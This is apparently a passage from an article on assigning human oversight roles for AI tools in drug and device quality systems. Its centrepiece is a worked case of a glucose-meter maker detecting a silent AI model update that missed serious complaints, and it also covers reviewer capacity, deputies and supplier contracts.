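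Bias becomes visible only when someone compares groups, so whoever makes the comparison has to be the first reviewer. The system owner can provide the data, but a clinician needs to choose the measure of illness, as the care-management algorithm showed. Quarterly comparisons are a compromise, because monthly figures for small groups may be too uncertain to use. QA checks that the comparison took place and that someone acted on it.

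Three people review drift signals first, as in the letter about the Michigan alert, except that a data scientist does the monitoring instead of the committee. The process owner decides how to respond because they can return staff to manual work, but they need QA's agreement to let drift continue for long.

The complaint specialist hears the customer's own words, and the engineer looks for the cause, as in the TruDi example. The process owner makes sure the clinician and the regulatory specialist each make their part of the decision. A drug complaint can belong in two rows because it may also need a safety review. Section 211.198 requires staff to determine whether the complaint describes a serious and unexpected side effect that the company must report.

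Most of the internal time limits are judgements because the rules rarely specify a number of hours. PIC/S's draft Annex 11 asks for "timely" responses to alarms. The former US rule on device complaints, reproduced in MedTech Intelligence's *Complaint Files*, required "uniform and timely" processing. A company can set its own limits by working backwards from the legal deadline. If a serious side-effect report due in 15 days waits ten days for its first reading, only five remain to confirm the facts and submit it.

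### What IT can detect, and what QA can't check

IT can often detect a model change before anyone else because it has the version numbers, configuration files and supplier notices. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 requires effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. CIOMS advises companies to track the AI's version separately from the rest of the software, since a new model could otherwise arrive in a minor update that appears unrelated to the AI.

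A log entry can't show what a software change means for patients. It might record that version 4.2 replaced version 4.1 at 2:10 a.m. The software may run with good response times and no error messages, but only someone who reads the complaints can discover that the new version classifies "they kept me in overnight" as a minor inconvenience.

IT could also make the opposite mistake and remove a useful alert because of a technical fault that affects no patient. The system owner should therefore tell the process owner about every model change and be ready to reverse it, but leave the medical judgement to others. During a cyberattack, however, IT may have to disconnect the system immediately and tell the process owner afterwards.

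Ownership goes wrong often enough that Australia's TGA lists control of system use and ownership among the general problems it finds at inspections.

QA's difficulty is different because it may have to audit its own decisions. If a QA manager approves a smaller review sample in March and audits the results in June, she has to decide whether her own approval was a mistake. She may defend it or miss the same fact she missed the first time, and in either case the company has no independent check on her decision.

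In the United States, the quality unit must make some decisions itself, so a drug company has to separate the roles within the unit. One member can approve the sample and another can audit it. The draft Annex 11 takes the same approach to reviewing audit trails. The second person should preferably not report to the first.

### Sixty hours of review

Any division of work fails if the reviewers run out of time. A hypothetical maker of home glucose meters receives 1,200 complaints a month. Its AI labels 10% as serious and classifies another 5% with low confidence. People review both groups, a total of 180 complaints a month. At 20 minutes each, this takes 60 hours, within the 80 the company has set aside.

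| Share sent to review | Complaints to review | Hours needed | Compared with the 80 hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 40 | 40 to spare |
| 15% | 180 | 60 | 20 to spare |
| 30% | 360 | 120 | 40 short |
| 100% | 1,200 | 400 | 320 short |

If the share doubles to 30%, 18 complaints join the queue each day, but the reviewers can handle only 12. After a month, 120 are waiting, and a new complaint waits ten working days. After two months, the wait is 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, which is almost all of the 30 days FDA allows for most device reports.

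The backlog also remains after the share returns to 15%. Nine complaints then arrive each day, which leaves the reviewers time for three old ones, so clearing the 120 left over from one bad month takes two months.

The company should therefore act before the queue gets long, for example by setting a limit of 24 complaints, which is two days' work. At the doubled rate, the queue would reach this limit on the fourth day. Reviewers would then first review the complaints with the greatest potential for harm, and the process owner would arrange two more hours of trained help a day. If nobody is available, the decision would go to senior management, which should allocate appropriate resources under the draft Annex 11. Meanwhile, a data scientist should find out why the share has doubled.

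The process owner could shorten the queue without more staff by having reviewers spend 13 minutes on each complaint instead of 20, or by adjusting the AI so that it sends them fewer complaints. Either change would make the figures look normal while increasing the risk of missing a serious complaint, so the process owner should need QA's approval to make it.

### One alert from start to closure

A falling alert rate can be more dangerous than a rising one. One Monday night, the glucose meter company's AI supplier installs a new version of the AI. The company's server records the change and the supplier sends a notice to an IT mailbox, but nobody tells the complaint department.

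The next day, the AI labels three complaints as serious instead of the usual six. This happens by chance on about one day in seven, so it isn't a reason to act. By the following Monday, it has labelled only 15 of 300 complaints as serious, half the usual 30. This sets off the company's alarm, which goes off when the weekly count falls below 20. Chance alone would cause that about once a year.

The reviewers haven't noticed a problem. They see fewer complaints than before, and their workload has fallen to 40 hours a month.

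The data scientist calls the complaint manager, who is the process owner, and IT confirms that the model changed a week earlier. There could be another explanation, such as a new meter with fewer faults, but the manager starts an interim control without waiting to find out. From that morning, people read every complaint that the AI labels non-serious.

That adds 54 complaints a day. A first reading of each to see whether anyone may have been hurt takes five minutes, or four and a half hours in total. Normal reviews take another two hours, and full reviews of the serious complaints this finds take about one more. The team has four hours a day but needs seven and a half, so the manager calls in trained colleagues from other departments.

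QA opens a deviation the same day because the model changed without going through change control. This would be a deviation even if the new version turned out to be better.

In the look-back, staff read all 270 complaints that the AI labelled as non-serious during the week without sending them to anyone. This takes 22.5 hours. A sample could show that there was a problem, but the company has to find every missed complaint because each may have its own legal deadline.

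A clinician confirms that 13 complaints were serious, and the regulatory specialist decides that the company must report two of them to FDA. The company received the older of the two nine days earlier and still has three weeks to report it. If the readers had found no serious complaints, the fall would probably have been real, and the manager could have asked to end the interim control.

Stopping a faulty process doesn't deal with what it has already done. Purolea had stopped production, but FDA still asked how the company would verify the products that remained on the market.

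In all 13 complaints, the customer mentioned the injury near the end of a long message. The supplier explains that the new version reads only the first 200 words, which makes it faster. The engineers had tested its speed and its accuracy on short messages.

The supplier restores the old version ten days after the update. Before the company again lets the AI's "non-serious" labels stand without a person reading the complaint, it tests the restored version on two sets of complaints. The first is the 13 missed complaints, and the second is 300 from the week before the update, which a clinician has classified without seeing the AI's labels. The AI labels 12 of the 13 as serious and marks the other as uncertain, which sends it to a person. Its results on the 300 meet the limits the company set when it first approved the system.

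The complaint manager requests the restart, the clinician accepts the remaining medical risk, and a QA specialist approves it. For the next four weeks, staff read ten randomly chosen "non-serious" complaints a day. They find no serious ones among the 200, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%. CIOMS calls such a period of close observation "hyper-care" and notes that immediate fixes may not be possible with AI, so people may have to intervene more.

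As corrective action, the company changes its supplier contract so that it can test each new version before release. Supplier notices now go to the change control team as well as IT. The company also checks its other tools from the same supplier. QA closes the deviation only after the next update has gone through the new procedure. A QA colleague who took no part in the restart audits the file.

The file should contain:

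- the version numbers, the time of each change and the supplier's notice
- the weekly chart and the alarm limit
- the 270 complaints, with the name of each reader and their decision
- the explanations that staff considered, and why they rejected them
- the test results and each person's reasons for agreeing to the restart

Companies can easily record a decision without the reasons for it. *AI Is Already Inside Your QMS. The Controls Haven’t Caught Up* (Wright, 2026) describes an investigator who picks one of several root causes proposed by an AI and closes the record. When an auditor later asks how the investigator chose it, the record contains only the conclusion. If the glucose meter company had used an AI to suggest causes, the file should include its suggestions and the evidence a person used to choose between them.

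### Deputies and alerts at night

The complaint manager could have been on holiday that Monday, so every decision-maker in the allocation table needs a deputy with the same training and authority. Deputies also need their own accounts to acknowledge critical alarms properly, because the draft Annex 11 treats almost all shared accounts as a violation of data integrity.

The QA specialist who checks the manager's decisions is a poor choice as the manager's deputy. If she has to step in during an emergency, someone else should check her decisions.

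An expert who can't be reached when the line is down at 2 a.m. is no better than none, according to the blog post *Annex 11 Section 5.1 “Cooperation”*. The blogger would also postpone a risk assessment involving patient safety and new technology if the product expert was unavailable. Waiting for an expert also works for restarting a machine, but not for every alert, because stopping can cause harm.

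What staff do at night should depend on what could happen before morning:

| Alert | If nobody answers within 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| Vial inspection: undecided vials rise sharply | Stop the line and hold the vials |
| Complaint sorting: serious complaints fall by half | Hold all automatic dismissals until morning |
| Hospital sepsis alert: far too many alerts | The senior clinician on duty decides whether to pause it and starts bedside checks |

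The 30-minute figure is a judgement. During the day, an unanswered alert could go first to the deputy and then to a senior manager. Anyone should be able to call QA directly if they think the process owner is ignoring a risk.

### Suppliers and small firms

A supplier can explain and repair a fault, but the company remains responsible for the system. Under the draft Annex 11, a contract should cover incident reporting, response times, testing of new versions and how the company keeps control of its data if it leaves the supplier. Companies need approved procedures with their own IT department that cover the same points. The 2011 annex applies until a revised version takes effect, as the software vendor Scilife notes, but a company can put these terms in a contract now, and device makers could copy them.

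BioPharm International recommends finding out before purchase whether the company can keep a model version and delay updates. If the supplier refuses, the company should at least require notice and be ready to review everything by hand after each update. The supplier's promised response time also has to fit the company's time limits, since a two-day response is too slow for an alarm that someone must resolve before the next shift.

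In a firm with six employees, the owner may run production, handle complaints and choose the software. One person can reasonably be both process owner and system owner, while an outside IT provider holds the administrator rights that the draft Annex 11 would keep from manufacturing staff. It is harder for one person to both make decisions and check them, so the firm may need a part-time quality specialist or a consultant to do the checks.

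Hiring a second person doesn't guarantee an independent check. In a letter to a sunscreen maker, FDA (2023) described a quality unit that included the letter's recipient and a regulatory consultant. The consultant told investigators that both had backdated review steps on batch records. Software that records the time of each review would make backdating harder. The consultant should also be free to report concerns to someone other than the person whose decisions they check, such as an outside director.

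A small firm may also need AI less. If it receives 20 complaints a month, one person can read them all in less than seven hours.
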